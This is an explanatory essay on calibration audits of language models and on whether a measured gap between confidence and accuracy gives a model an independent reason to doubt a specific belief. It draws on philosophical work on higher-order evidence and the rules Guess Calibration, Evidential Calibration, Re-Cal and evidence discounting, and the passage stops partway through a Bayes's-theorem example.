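# Whether calibration audits give a model an independent reason to doubt a specific belief

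## What a calibration audit measures

A calibration audit compares how confident a language model is in its answers with how often those answers are right. Auditors ask the model hundreds or thousands of questions, get an answer and a probability for each, mark the answers, and check whether the probabilities match the share of answers that were correct. Such tests are now routine. Scale AI, which co-created the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, ranks models on it by accuracy but also publishes a calibration error for each, based on the confidence the models state. Psychologists run the same kind of test on people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, they usually find that high confidence tends to be overconfidence.

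A calibration audit produces a statistic about many answers. It is much less clear what that statistic means for a particular belief for which the model has its own evidence.

Some definitions first. Confidence is the probability that a model or a person gives to a claim (philosophers call it credence). The hit rate of a group of answers is the share of them that are right. A model is calibrated if its hit rate matches its confidence at every level, so that it is right on 70% of the answers it gives at 70%, and so on up and down the scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) puts the condition in one line. Let C be the stated confidence, and let Z be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then for a calibrated model

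Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C.

A model is overconfident when its hit rate is lower than its confidence, and underconfident when its hit rate is higher. The same model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, so auditors often plot the hit rate at each level. This plot is called the calibration curve, and for a calibrated model it is a straight diagonal line.

Nobody can check calibration one answer at a time. If a model gives 95% confidence to an answer that turns out to be wrong, 95% may still have been the right confidence, since one in twenty such answers should be wrong. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that a real case normally has a single outcome, which does not reveal the probability behind it. They therefore built artificial worlds in which they could compute the true probability for every case, including a world of simulated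 companies that may default on their debts. Auditors who ask about the real world cannot compute that probability, so they group answers given with similar confidence and measure the share that are correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the calibration curve for one believer and one proposition as the objective probability that the proposition is true, given that the believer holds it with confidence x. An audit estimates a coarser curve, pooled over a whole batch of questions.

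### How an audit runs

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues audited 15 models, all since superseded, by a procedure short enough to follow from start to finish.

The researchers began with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A quarter were spatial puzzles, a quarter were exact calculations, a quarter asked for a specific word in a well-known text, and the rest asked for things that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One researcher wrote them all by hand, and the team kept them private. Questions like these, which were not used in the model's training, are called held-out questions. If the model had been trained on the questions and their answers, it could answer from memory, and its hit rate would be a poor guide to its performance on new questions.

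To build the answer key, the team computed the mathematical answers directly and checked the others against primary sources. They then asked each model every question, requesting a letter and a number from 0 to 100, and repeated the whole set three times. They counted a refusal or an unreadable reply as a random guess at 25%. Dropping those replies would have made the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they were.

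A person, a program or another model has to grade the answers. Multiple-choice answers are trivial to grade because the grader only compares two letters. Free-text answers are harder because the grader has to recognise, for example, that a date in figures and the same date in words are the same answer, and graders sometimes get this wrong.

Some audits have no answer key. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. They accepted a solution only if the proof-checking program Lean had verified a formal proof and a separate check confirmed that the formal statement matched the original conjecture. They excluded 13 entries, mostly because the problem had already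 been solved or the statement was defective. On the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance was 61.7%, and it solved nine (10.3%).

Once the answers are marked right or wrong, the simplest summary is the calibration gap, the average confidence minus the hit rate. It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence, so overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error avoids some of this cancellation. The auditors sort the answers into bands of confidence, take the absolute value of the gap in each band, and average these values, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The result depends on how wide they make the bands. The Brier score, which needs no bands, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

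### Calibrated and uninformative

A model can be calibrated without being accurate, and vice versa. A model that is right 90% of the time but always assigns 99% confidence to its answers is accurate but overconfident. If it were right 40% of the time and assigned 40% confidence, it would be calibrated but wrong too often to rely on.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about the particular day. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days in every 100. One forecaster says "30%" every morning and is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. A second forecaster looks at the sky and says "60%" on 40 of the days, when it rains on 24, and "10%" on the other 60, when it rains on 6. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they partly separate the wet days from the dry ones. Both forecasters have an expected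 calibration error of zero, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.21.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated the same contrast with 100,000 questions in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. A predictor that always stated the overall average had a calibration error of 0.00, but its AUROC was 0.50, the same as chance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

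Conversely, a model can be badly miscalibrated while its confidence still helps identify which answers are more likely to be right. In the conjecture study, Khaitan and colleagues found that the model solved only 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given a probability of 75% or more, but it solved an even smaller share of the others, 5 of 70. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714.

### The same model on different questions

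A model can be well calibrated on one task and overconfident on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell AI-made portraits from real photographs, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave the same model finance and insurance questions, along with the documents that held the answers. The model's confidence was at least 90% on all 123 answers (41 questions, three runs each) and averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the grader failed some correct answers for how they were written, and 41 questions is a small sample. Even so, the gap was far larger than the one on portraits.

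Calibration varies just as much among newer models, which can be underconfident or overconfident. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the person who wrote a given text. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17.5% confidence and was right 27.0% of the time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 42.8% confidence and was right 5.4% of the time.

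Calibration can also vary between confidence levels within a single test. In the document audit by Sánchez, Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers at 90% confidence or above. Its average confidence in those answers was 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. It gave another 20 answers at 80% to 89%, with an average confidence of 86.2%, but only 65% of those were right. With so few answers, the difference may partly be luck. Still, someone who wants to know about a belief held at 95% should look first at the answers given at 95%, not at an average over all answers.

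### The treaty

This report uses an invented example from here on. A model reads a scanned document and concludes with 95% confidence that two states signed a certain treaty in 1871. The model has also been audited on 2,000 held-out questions. It gave 400 of its answers at about 95% confidence, and 320 of those (80%) were right.

Of the 400 answers, sixty were about dates, and the model had read forty from scanned documents. No answer was in both groups.

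| Answers given at about 95% confidence | Number | Right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| About dates | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Read from scanned documents | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Neither | 300 | 238 | 79% |

The treaty belief belongs to both groups, since it is about a date and the model got it from a scan. The audit therefore contains no past answer quite like it, and the two closest groups have different figures, 90% and 70%. It is hard to decide which figure to use, if either.

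If we assume for now that the answer key and the marking are correct, bad luck does not plausibly explain the 80%. A calibrated model would get about 380 of 400 such answers right, and if the questions are independent, the number would rarely differ from 380 by more than about nine. This model fell short by 60. It was overconfident by 15 points at this level of confidence on this batch of questions.

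Suppose the model had instead given 80% confidence on all 400 answers. Its calibration gap on them would have been zero, and its Brier score on them would have improved from 0.1825 to 0.16, but its confidence would still not have shown which 80 were wrong. Its actual confidence doesn't show this either, because it was roughly the same for all 400. Within this group, the model is in the position of the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. Anything that distinguishes the treaty answer from the wrong ones would have to be found elsewhere, and the natural place to look is the evidence about the treaty.

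First-order evidence bears directly on whether a claim is true. Here, it consists of the figures on the scanned page and whatever else the model knows about the treaty. Higher-order evidence, such as the audit result, bears on how well the believer judges.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case much like the treaty one. A witness saw a murder at close range and is confident that the murderer is number three in the line-up. The witness then learns of research showing that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. This seems to call for some doubt, but it is hard to see what would entitle the witness to disregard the evidence of having been there and seen the man's face. The model's position differs in that the discouraging statistics come from its own past answers, not other people's.

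None of the audit's 2,000 questions was about this treaty, and the result would have been the same if the two states had signed in 1872, so it is hard to see how the audit could bear on the year. On the other hand, the model also had evidence for the 80 answers it got wrong, and it thought that evidence justified 95% confidence. It could presumably have defended each of those answers much as it might now defend 1871.

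A model is 95% confident, based on its own first-order evidence, that two states signed a treaty in 1871. It then learns that 80% of its 400 audited answers at that confidence level were right. Should this higher-order evidence change its confidence about the treaty, and if so, under what conditions? Higher-order evidence can also support more confidence. If 396 of the 400 answers (99%) had been right, the same reasoning that supports lowering the model's confidence from 95% would support raising it.

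## What makes a reason for doubt independent

The model could be wrong about 1871 even if nobody had ever audited it, because scans are blurry and any reader can mistake one digit for another. But it could be wrong about almost any of its beliefs, so if the mere possibility of error were a reason to lower its confidence about the treaty, it would be a reason to lower its confidence in all of them.

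Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses an invented experiment to distinguish possible error from probable error. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. One volunteer goes home convinced by the data that they do. The experimenters then email to say that half of the volunteers saw a video with hidden cues, which led everyone who saw them to the same reading of the data. They won't disclose who was in which half. The volunteer now has evidence that they were primed with about 50% probability, so they would be reasoning poorly if they concluded that pets do help, because the data showed it, and that they were lucky to have watched the harmless video. An experimenter who idly wonders about hidden cues can dismiss the worry in much the same way, because there is no evidence that anybody primed the experimenter.

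A model may also know roughly how often it goes wrong and have allowed for it. Suppose the model is right nine times in ten when it is 90% confident. If it lowered its confidence in all these answers to 80%, it would become underconfident. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* describes someone who is inclined to be more than 92% confident in a claim but settles on 92% because of past mistakes. Reminding this person that people make mistakes should not lower their confidence again.

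The treaty audit found four times as many errors as the model's confidence implied. This can count as evidence that the model is mistaken about the treaty, even though 1871 is still probably the right year. Vavova uses "mistaken" to cover overconfidence and unreliability as well as false belief.

A measured gap between confidence and accuracy can also be a reason for more confidence. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines someone who hopes to go hiking, studies the weather data and puts the chance of rain at 50%. The hiker then gets good evidence that they tend to be too optimistic about the weather, and should now think rain is more likely than that.

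### The pilot's bad argument

The standard case in this literature is about a pilot. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the gauges, dials and maps, does the calculations and concludes that she does, which is what her evidence supports. Then she checks her altitude and realises that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude reach the right conclusion only half the time.

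The pilot's altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it would still be reckless for her to head out over the Pacific relying on her calculation. She might try to reassure herself with an argument from two true premises. The gauges and maps show that there is enough fuel, and she concluded that there is enough fuel, so the altitude can't have affected her.

But a pilot who had got the calculation wrong could say the same thing. Suppose a hundred pilots work out their fuel at this altitude and fifty get it wrong. All hundred can find that the gauges seem to support their conclusions and declare themselves immune. The argument would reassure Aisha whether or not hypoxia had impaired her, so she can't use it to tell whether it had.

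If people could use the reasoning in doubt to dismiss a reason for doubting it, they could dismiss any amount of evidence against it. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, gives an example from pure logic. Carmen learns two facts from an impeccable source and correctly deduces a third, about who went to a party. She then discovers that someone slipped her a drug that makes people get such deductions wrong 20% of the time, as she herself has many times before. Christensen thinks her confidence should drop to about 80%, even though her premises are not in doubt and her deduction is valid. If she could use the deduction to show that the drug had not affected her this time, she could do so however strong the drug was.

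Some philosophers deny that Aisha should become any less sure about the fuel. On the steadfast view, she should dismiss the warning. On the level-splitting view, she should stay sure about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that belief. Defenders of both views have to explain why staying confident looks so unreasonable.

The model's version of Aisha's argument is that the page shows 1871 and the model concluded 1871, so this must be one of its correct answers. The same argument would have led to the conclusion that all 80 of its wrong answers were correct.

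Unlike Aisha, the model has no specific cause to suspect, such as thin air or a drug. The audit found only that it makes too many errors. The doubt remains, because evidence can make it more likely that one's thinking has gone wrong without showing why, as Christensen observes about disagreement.

### Setting the reasoning aside

If Aisha may not use the calculation as evidence of its own reliability, she needs some other basis for judging it. Philosophers first worked on this problem for disagreements between people. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that when someone learns that an adviser disagrees with them, their probability of being right should equal their prior conditional probability that they would be right. This is the probability they would have assigned before thinking the issue through or hearing the adviser's view, given what they have since learned about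 the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose someone thinks beforehand that, if they and a friend disagree in hot weather, there is an 80% chance that the friend will be the one in error. When they do disagree in hot weather, they should be 80% confident that the friend is wrong.

The same rule can be written for the treaty. Let R be the claim that the model's answer is right, and K what the model knows about the circumstances in which it reached that answer, including the audit. Then its probability should be

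P(R) = P₀(R | K),

where P₀ is the model's probability with its reading of the page set aside.

For Elga, a person's "prior" view is what they believe when they set the disputed reasoning aside, which need not be what they believed at an earlier time. They may have thought the issue through years before meeting the adviser, so there may never have been a time when they knew the adviser but had no view of the issue. They can still set that reasoning aside, just as they could ask what they would think of Jennifer Lopez if they ignored the tabloids. "Prior" has to be read this way for the model too, since it may have read the treaty before anyone audited it.

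The circumstances can include how much scratch paper each person had, how much coffee they had drunk, how confident they felt, and whether the sum involved carrying many 1s, but not the whole chain of reasoning. Someone who tried to judge how likely they were to be right given every step would have to work through the problem again, using the reasoning they were supposed to set aside.

Christensen calls the general requirement Independence, which has nothing to do with statistical independence. Under the original version, which was about disagreement, one should decide how much weight another person's opinion deserves "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". Nobody disagrees with the model about the treaty, so this case needs a version that applies to one's own reliability. Christensen (2018) supplies one in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*,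 using the example of a medical resident who has been awake for 27 hours and has just worked out a drug dosage. The resident should judge how far to trust that dosage without relying on the reasoning that led to it from the patient's chart.

This still allows some use of the chart itself. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. The bill has three 7s in it, and one friend knows that the other is bad at sums with 7s. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen argues that the friend who knows this may take the 7s into account, even though they are part of the evidence from which both friends calculated. But the friend has to set aside the direct support that the figures give to one answer.

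### No reason to trust, or a reason to distrust

Independence is a rule about how to assess one's reliability, and it leaves open what to do if the assessment finds no independent reason either way. Vavova compares two answers. The demanding rule requires people to revise a belief to the extent that they lack good independent reason to think they are not mistaken, while the modest rule requires them to revise it to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Christensen draws the same contrast for disagreement, and both philosophers favour the modest rule.

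They reject the demanding rule because it leads to scepticism. Someone who wonders whether they are a brain in a vat calls all their beliefs into question at once, and so has nothing independent left to show that their faculties work. Under the demanding rule, they would have to give up nearly everything they believe. Christensen makes the same point with a man in an aluminium foil hat who has seen Elvis in a waffle and thinks that only people with foil hats can think straight. He disputes so many of one's beliefs, including the belief that one is sane, that one has little undisputed evidence of being the better judge. Under the demanding rule, one would therefore have to move towards his opinions.

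The modest rule avoids this result. To be moved by the man in the hat, we would need a good reason to think he reasons about as well as we do, and we know too little about him to have one. The rule also fits the case of the volunteers. Neither the experimenter nor the volunteer can prove that nobody primed them, but only the volunteer has evidence of a 50% chance of having been primed.

The two rules differ for a model that nobody has audited. The demanding rule requires it to lose confidence in its belief about the treaty because nothing outside its own reading supports that reading. An audit would not satisfy this rule either, since the model would need independent reason to trust the answer key, and then independent reason to trust that reason. Under the modest rule, an unaudited model may keep its 95% until it has some evidence against it. This is a little uncomfortable, because the model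 may be wildly overconfident. But the absence of an audit is not evidence of overconfidence, and the modest rule allows other evidence, such as poor results for very similar models. Once the model learns that it was right on 320 of 400 answers, it has a positive reason for doubt.

### Does this make rationality too easy?

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that setting evidence aside makes rational belief too easy to achieve. In one of Kelly's cases, which Christensen retells, two people think each other equally reliable. Their shared evidence supports 20% confidence in some claim, but one of them has arrived at 70% and the other at 90%. When they learn of the disagreement, they put their own reasoning aside and settle on 80%. They seem to have done what was asked of them, but their confidence is still far above what the evidence supports.

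The treaty example illustrates the objection. Suppose the page clearly reads 1877 and the model misread it. When the model is told about the audit, it lowers its confidence in its answer to 80%. It would be odd to call that a rational level of confidence in a date that the page plainly contradicts.

Christensen agrees that it would be odd, and offers two replies. The first is that a belief based on botched reasoning is defective even if the believer later adjusts it sensibly. The second is that someone can respond correctly to one piece of evidence without having a rational belief all things considered. A rule for handling disagreement, or an audit, can't be expected to repair every earlier mistake. The page still counts against the model's answer, and the best thing the model could do is read it properly. This seems right, and it shows how limited Independence is. The model sets its reading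 of the page aside only to judge how far to trust that reading, and what the page says is still evidence.

However, a believer who got everything right must also become less confident. Christensen accepts this because he sees nothing irrational in respecting evidence that happens to be misleading. In the audit, lowering all 400 answers from 95% to 80% would raise the Brier penalty on each right answer from 0.0025 to 0.04 and cut the penalty on each wrong answer from 0.9025 to 0.64. The total penalty would fall, but each of the 320 right answers would score worse. If the model read the treaty correctly, its answer about the treaty would be one of these, and would score worse because of errors the model made on other questions.

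### When the details of the reasoning matter

Another objection is that people often have to look at their reasoning to judge how reliable it was. Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving describe a maths test that sometimes includes decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. A test-taker working on a dice problem is drawn to answer C, then sees that C counts the 2 twice and chooses A. A friend who is equally good at such tests chooses C. The test-taker can surely conclude that the friend fell for the decoy, but that conclusion seems to come directly from the test-taker's own reasoning about the dice.

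In reply, Christensen distinguishes relying on one's reasoning from relying on facts about it. Suppose a person seems to have spotted a decoy, and a friend chose the answer that person rejected. These are facts about the person's reasoning. The person is usually right in situations like that, and could have said so before seeing the problem.

Christensen then changes the case to find out which consideration justifies dismissing the friend. Suppose the test also contains, just as often, correct answers that look like decoys. In past disputes where one rejected an apparent decoy and the friend chose it, the friend was right half the time. The reasoning about the dice is the same as before, including the apparent discovery that C counts the 2 twice, but dismissing the friend would now be wrong. If the mathematics alone had justified the dismissal in the original case, it should justify it here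 too. This reply is strong because it does not depend on anyone's hunch about which train of thought is more natural.

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, raises a harder version of the objection. A tenant at 10 Maple Street keeps getting mail for Adams, who used to live there. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams still lives there. The tenant may obviously discount her belief, because only the tenant and a roommate live in the flat. But this is also the tenant's original reason for thinking that Adams has gone. Under Independence, the tenant may therefore cite having more evidence than Priscilla, but not the evidence itself. Lord finds it bizarre to allow the first and forbid the second. Finding another ground for discounting Priscilla's belief would not answer the objection, because Lord's complaint is that Independence forbids a perfectly good one.

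Independence restricts only one step. Once people have independent grounds to trust their own view, Christensen allows them to use it freely, including to explain where someone else went wrong. It also matters that the tenant has no evidence of being bad at knowing who lives in the flat. Priscilla's opinion is hardly such evidence, since she has seen only the mail.

Lord has a second case without that feature. The roommate, Mark, has all the same evidence as the tenant and still thinks that Adams lives there. Lord thinks the tenant can dismiss this by pointing to the evidence, even if Mark is sober and in his right mind. That may be right, but suppose the two of them had disagreed in this way forty times before, and Mark had been right in twenty. The evidence about Adams would be the same, but pointing to it would no longer seem enough. Lord may be right that people can cite their original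 reasons when nothing has called those reasons into question, but a measured record of error does.

### What the treaty audit has to be like

An audit gives the model an independent reason to revise its 95% confidence only if the audit found a gap that the 95% does not already reflect. The treaty audit did, provided the model did not have the result when it arrived at 95%. If the model had started at 99% and dropped to 95% because of the audit, lowering its confidence again would count the same errors twice.

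The audit must also be about this model's judgement. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that distorts algebra, in which he has a 50% chance of having taken the active pill. That chance gives him a reason to doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but someone else working on the same problem can ignore it. Similarly, a historian who reads the scanned treaty has no reason to worry about the model's audit.

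Next, the result must not depend on the model's reading of the treaty. It doesn't, because the audit never asked about this treaty. That fact earlier made the audit look irrelevant to the year. It is also what makes the audit independent. (If the model had graded its own answers, the count might depend on the same faulty judgement that the audit was meant to test.)

The model must then apply the audit result to the treaty without relying on its belief that the date is 1871. Christensen's remark about what one could have said before seeing the problem provides a test. The model can use the fact that it would be reading a date from a scan, along with its hit rates for dates and for scans, because all of this was available in advance. It can also count the fact that it compared the last digit with other digits on the page, if it has a record of how answers checked in that way turn out. It can't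 use its judgment that the last digit is plainly a 1, because that was not available until it read the scan.

The model must also be able to understand the audit using abilities that the audit does not put in doubt. An audit showing that the model was unreliable at everything, including reading reports and comparing percentages, would undermine the model's grounds for believing its results. The treaty audit found nothing that bad, and to understand it the model only has to grasp that 320 is 80% of 400.

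The modest rule requires a good independent reason, and a reason can be independent without being good. A horoscope, for example, is independent of the model's reading of the page. The treaty audit is a much better candidate because it tested the same model at the same level of confidence, on questions that included dates and scanned documents.

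## Rules for turning a hit rate into a degree of confidence

The audit gives the model a reason to be less than 95% confident in its answer of 1871. The obvious new confidence is 80%, because 80% of the answers it gave with 95% confidence were right. Several philosophers have tried to find the general rule behind this adjustment. Their rules mostly give the same number but differ on which claim the model should hold with that confidence, and the simplest ones give the wrong confidence when a claim was unlikely from the start.

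### Treating a belief like a thermometer reading

We trust a thermometer only as far as we think it reliable. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own beliefs in the same way. White discusses, without quite defending, a rule that Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, call Guess Calibration. If someone concludes from their evidence that p is true, then

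P(p) = their prior expected reliability about p.

"Prior" means, as it did for Elga, that the person estimates their reliability while setting aside the reasoning behind the conclusion. The reliability is "expected" because people are often unsure how reliable they are and have to average over the possibilities. If a model assigns equal probability to being right 75% of the time and being right 85% of the time, its expected reliability is 80%.

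White thinks of reliability as a propensity, which may differ from the actual record. A good thermometer, for example, might by some fluke give mostly wrong readings. So the 320 right answers out of 400 are evidence of how reliable the model is when it is 95% confident, but its true reliability could be 78% or 82%. If the model's best estimate is 80%, then under Guess Calibration it should be 80% confident in 1871.

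This assumes that the model can count its own 95% confidence among the circumstances in which it answered, as Elga's rule allows. If it had to ignore how sure it was, it would use its hit rate on all 2,000 questions, including those where it was barely more than guessing.

Under Guess Calibration, once the model has concluded that the year is 1871, the page makes no further difference to its confidence. Sliwa and Horowitz think this is a serious fault, and they illustrate it with a story. Anton, an anaesthesiologist, has to choose between two doses, A and B. He studies complicated medical evidence that strongly supports B, and becomes highly confident in B. Then Sam, the hospital cafeteria's chef, confesses that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata. Doctors who have eaten them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. (The mushrooms were in fact ordinary porcini, but neither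 man has any reason to suspect it.) Anton's colleague Ana has studied the same evidence, wrongly concluded that A is the right dose, and heard the same confession.

Under Guess Calibration, Anton is fully rational to be 60% confident in B and Ana is fully rational to be 60% confident in A, even though only Anton read the evidence correctly. Sliwa and Horowitz find the result even harder to accept when there are no mushrooms. Suppose someone who has never misjudged evidence before sees evidence that supports 80% confidence in a claim, but she gets it backwards and becomes 80% confident that the claim is false. She had every reason to expect to be right 80% of the time, so her confidence satisfies Guess Calibration.

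### Giving the evidence a say

Sliwa and Horowitz propose a different rule, Evidential Calibration. When the evidence favours p over not-p,

P(p) = the expected reliability of one's educated guess that p.

An educated guess is the answer someone would pick if they had to choose, even if they are not sure enough to believe it. The evidence favours p if, given that evidence, it is rational to be more confident in p than in not-p. If it favours neither, the rule does not apply. Under this rule, both doctors should be 60% confident in B, so Anton is rational if he reaches that confidence, and Ana is not fully rational if she ends up 60% confident in A.

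When people have no doubts about how well they read the evidence, the rule bases their confidence on the evidence alone. In Sliwa and Horowitz's example, rain follows a given kind of weather data 75% of the time, so someone who is certain they have understood the data should be 75% confident of rain.

If the treaty page reads 1871, Evidential Calibration and Guess Calibration both give 80% confidence in 1871. If the page reads 1877 and the model misread it as 1871, Guess Calibration still gives 80% confidence in 1871, but Evidential Calibration apparently requires 80% confidence in 1877.

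But the model has no way of following this second instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection for Ana, who has learned that doctors in her condition are right 60% of the time. She can't tell from this whether she is one of those who got it wrong, so if she tried to follow Evidential Calibration, she would become 60% confident in A, the dose she takes the evidence to support. Also, the 60% is how often doctors' guesses are right, and Ana never guessed B, so it is unclear why she should be 60% confident in B.

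A defender could reply that a standard can be good even if people often can't tell whether they have met it. Nobody rejects "Believe what your evidence supports" on the grounds that people who misjudge their evidence can't see that they have. But this reply leads to another difficulty, which the encyclopedia also raises. Under Evidential Calibration, people must respond to what their evidence really supports, but they need only match the reliability they *expect* to have. Anton ate porcini, and his real reliability is much higher than 60%. If Ana's confidence has to fit the facts about her evidence, it isn't obvious why Anton's doesn't have to fit the facts about his reliability.

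### Deriving the rule from probability

Both rules take for granted that confidence should match reliability. Roush, in *Second Guessing*, tries to derive a version of this from more basic principles. (Roush also wrote the encyclopedia entry that criticises Evidential Calibration.)

Roush begins with the eyewitness to the murder, who was 95% sure before learning of the research on overconfidence. There is a well-known principle that seems to forbid any change of mind here. Christensen calls it Self-Respect:

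P(q | P(q) = n) = n.

In words, given that I am n confident in q, I should be n confident in q. This sounds almost undeniable, and Roush thinks it is correct as long as I know of no other relevant probabilities. Merely noticing that I am 95% confident gives me no reason to be more or less confident. But the witness has also learned something about how often people like that are right, and Roush argues that the principle fails when extended to such cases.

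To say what should happen in those cases, Roush writes the information about reliability as a separate claim, using PR for objective probability and P for the believer's own confidence. Let q be the claim that the two states signed the treaty in 1871. If we take the audit at face value, it supplies one point on the model's calibration curve:

PR(q | P(q) = 0.95) = 0.80.

How confident should the model be in q, given that it is 95% confident and that this claim about its reliability is true? When the model is 95% confident, the objective probability is 80%, and it is 95% confident, so the objective probability of q is 80%. The next step uses the Principal Principle, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis:

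P(q | PR(q) = y) = y.

Someone who knows that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and has no inside information about the toss, should be 80% confident in heads. By the same principle, the model should be 80% confident in 1871. Roush calls the general result Cal:

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

Cal describes how a person's opinions should fit together at one time. To turn it into a rule for changing one's mind, Roush adds conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule that on learning something, one should adopt the confidence that one previously had conditional on it. This gives Re-Cal, in which the x is the confidence the person had before learning about their reliability:

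P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = x and PR(q | P_old(q) = x) = y) = y.

One step in this derivation is less innocent than it looks. From "the objective probability is 80% when the model is 95% confident" and "the model is 95% confident", it doesn't strictly follow that the objective probability is 80%. Roush needs the further assumption that, given that the model is 95% confident, it is objectively certain that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* give a way around this. They use a variant of the Principal Principle,

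P(q | B and PR(q | B) = y) = y,

where B can be any claim. If B is the claim that the model is 95% confident in q, this simply is Cal.

It is also odd to speak of an objective probability that a treaty was signed in 1871, because the states either signed it that year or they didn't. If chance is something like a coin's tendency to land heads, the chance that they signed it is now 0 or 1. Roush therefore needs the principle to hold for other kinds of objective probability, such as the share of similar answers that are right. That seems reasonable, although someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

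Roush's rule takes account of the first-order evidence, because that evidence led the model to 95%, and the 95% determines which point on the curve to use. If the page had been more blurred and the model had settled on 60%, the rule would have used its hit rate at 60%. If that rate were 70%, Re-Cal would have raised the model's confidence. Unlike Evidential Calibration, the rule uses what the believer makes of the evidence, so Ana can follow it. The drawback is that a model that misread 1877 as 1871 will end up 80% confident in 1871, just as it would under Guess Calibration.

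### When the model is unsure about the audit

So far the model has taken it as settled that its hit rate at 95% confidence is 80%. But it might wonder whether the answer key was sound or whether the auditors tested the version of the model now in use. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to such cases with a weighted average. Let C be the claim that the model was 95% confident and that its hit rate at that level is 80%. Then

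P_new(q) = P_old(q | C) × P_new(C) + P_old(q | not C) × P_new(not C).

Suppose the model is 70% sure of C, and thinks that if C is false then its hit rate is 95%, so that it was calibrated all along. Its new confidence in 1871 should be

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.845.

The second term can matter a lot. If the model considered every hit rate from 0 to 1 equally likely in the event that C was false, the average would be 0.5, and its new confidence would be 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.71. The model is equally sure of the audit in both cases, but the results differ by more than 13 points.

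Roush works through the pilot's case in a similar way. The pilot starts out 99% confident that she has enough fuel, then thinks there is a 50% chance that her calculation was unreliable. If it was, the right probability could be almost anything, so she uses 0.5 for that possibility. Her new confidence is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 74.5%. If she had started at 70%, the same news would have lowered her confidence only to 60%, and if she had started at 50%, it wouldn't have changed. The usual verdict is that the pilot should drop to 50%. Roush's answer differs mainly because she takes the warning to mean that half of the pilots at that altitude are impaired and the rest are as reliable as ever, rather than that pilots at that altitude get the answer right half the time.

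### Discounting the evidence

Ye (2022), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, defends a fourth rule, Evidence-Discounting Calibrationism. As the name suggests, people respond to bad news about their reliability by giving their evidence less weight. The rule keeps the idea that people should align their confidence with their reliability, but Ye argues that it avoids the main difficulties of the traditional version.

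Part of the motivation is a puzzle about how evidence of unreliability can affect a belief at all. As Ye points out, when a detective learns that someone has drugged him, the fingerprints still point to the suspect. Ye compares evidence to a knife. We shouldn't use a broken knife, or even a good one if we have reason to think our hands will shake uncontrollably. The analogy supports a view called bracketing, which requires the detective to set the fingerprints aside altogether.

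Discounting is a less drastic response, which I illustrate here with arithmetic that is not Ye's. Suppose that before reading the page, the model thought 1871 was as likely as not. To reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, it must have multiplied its odds by 19 after reading the page. If its readings justify multiplying the odds only by 4, it should end up at 4 to 1, or 80%. Discounting gives the same answer here as matching confidence to the hit rate, but only because the model started from even odds.

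### Claims that were unlikely to begin with

Suppose the model has read a good history of the period, which left it 90% confident that the year was 1877 and 10% confident that it was 1871. A source then reports 1871. The source gets such questions right 80% of the time, whichever of the two years is correct. How confident should the model now be in 1871?

By Bayes's theorem, if h is the source's reliability and π is the prior probability of the claim it reports,

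P(claim | report) = hπ / [hπ + (1 − h)(1 − π)].

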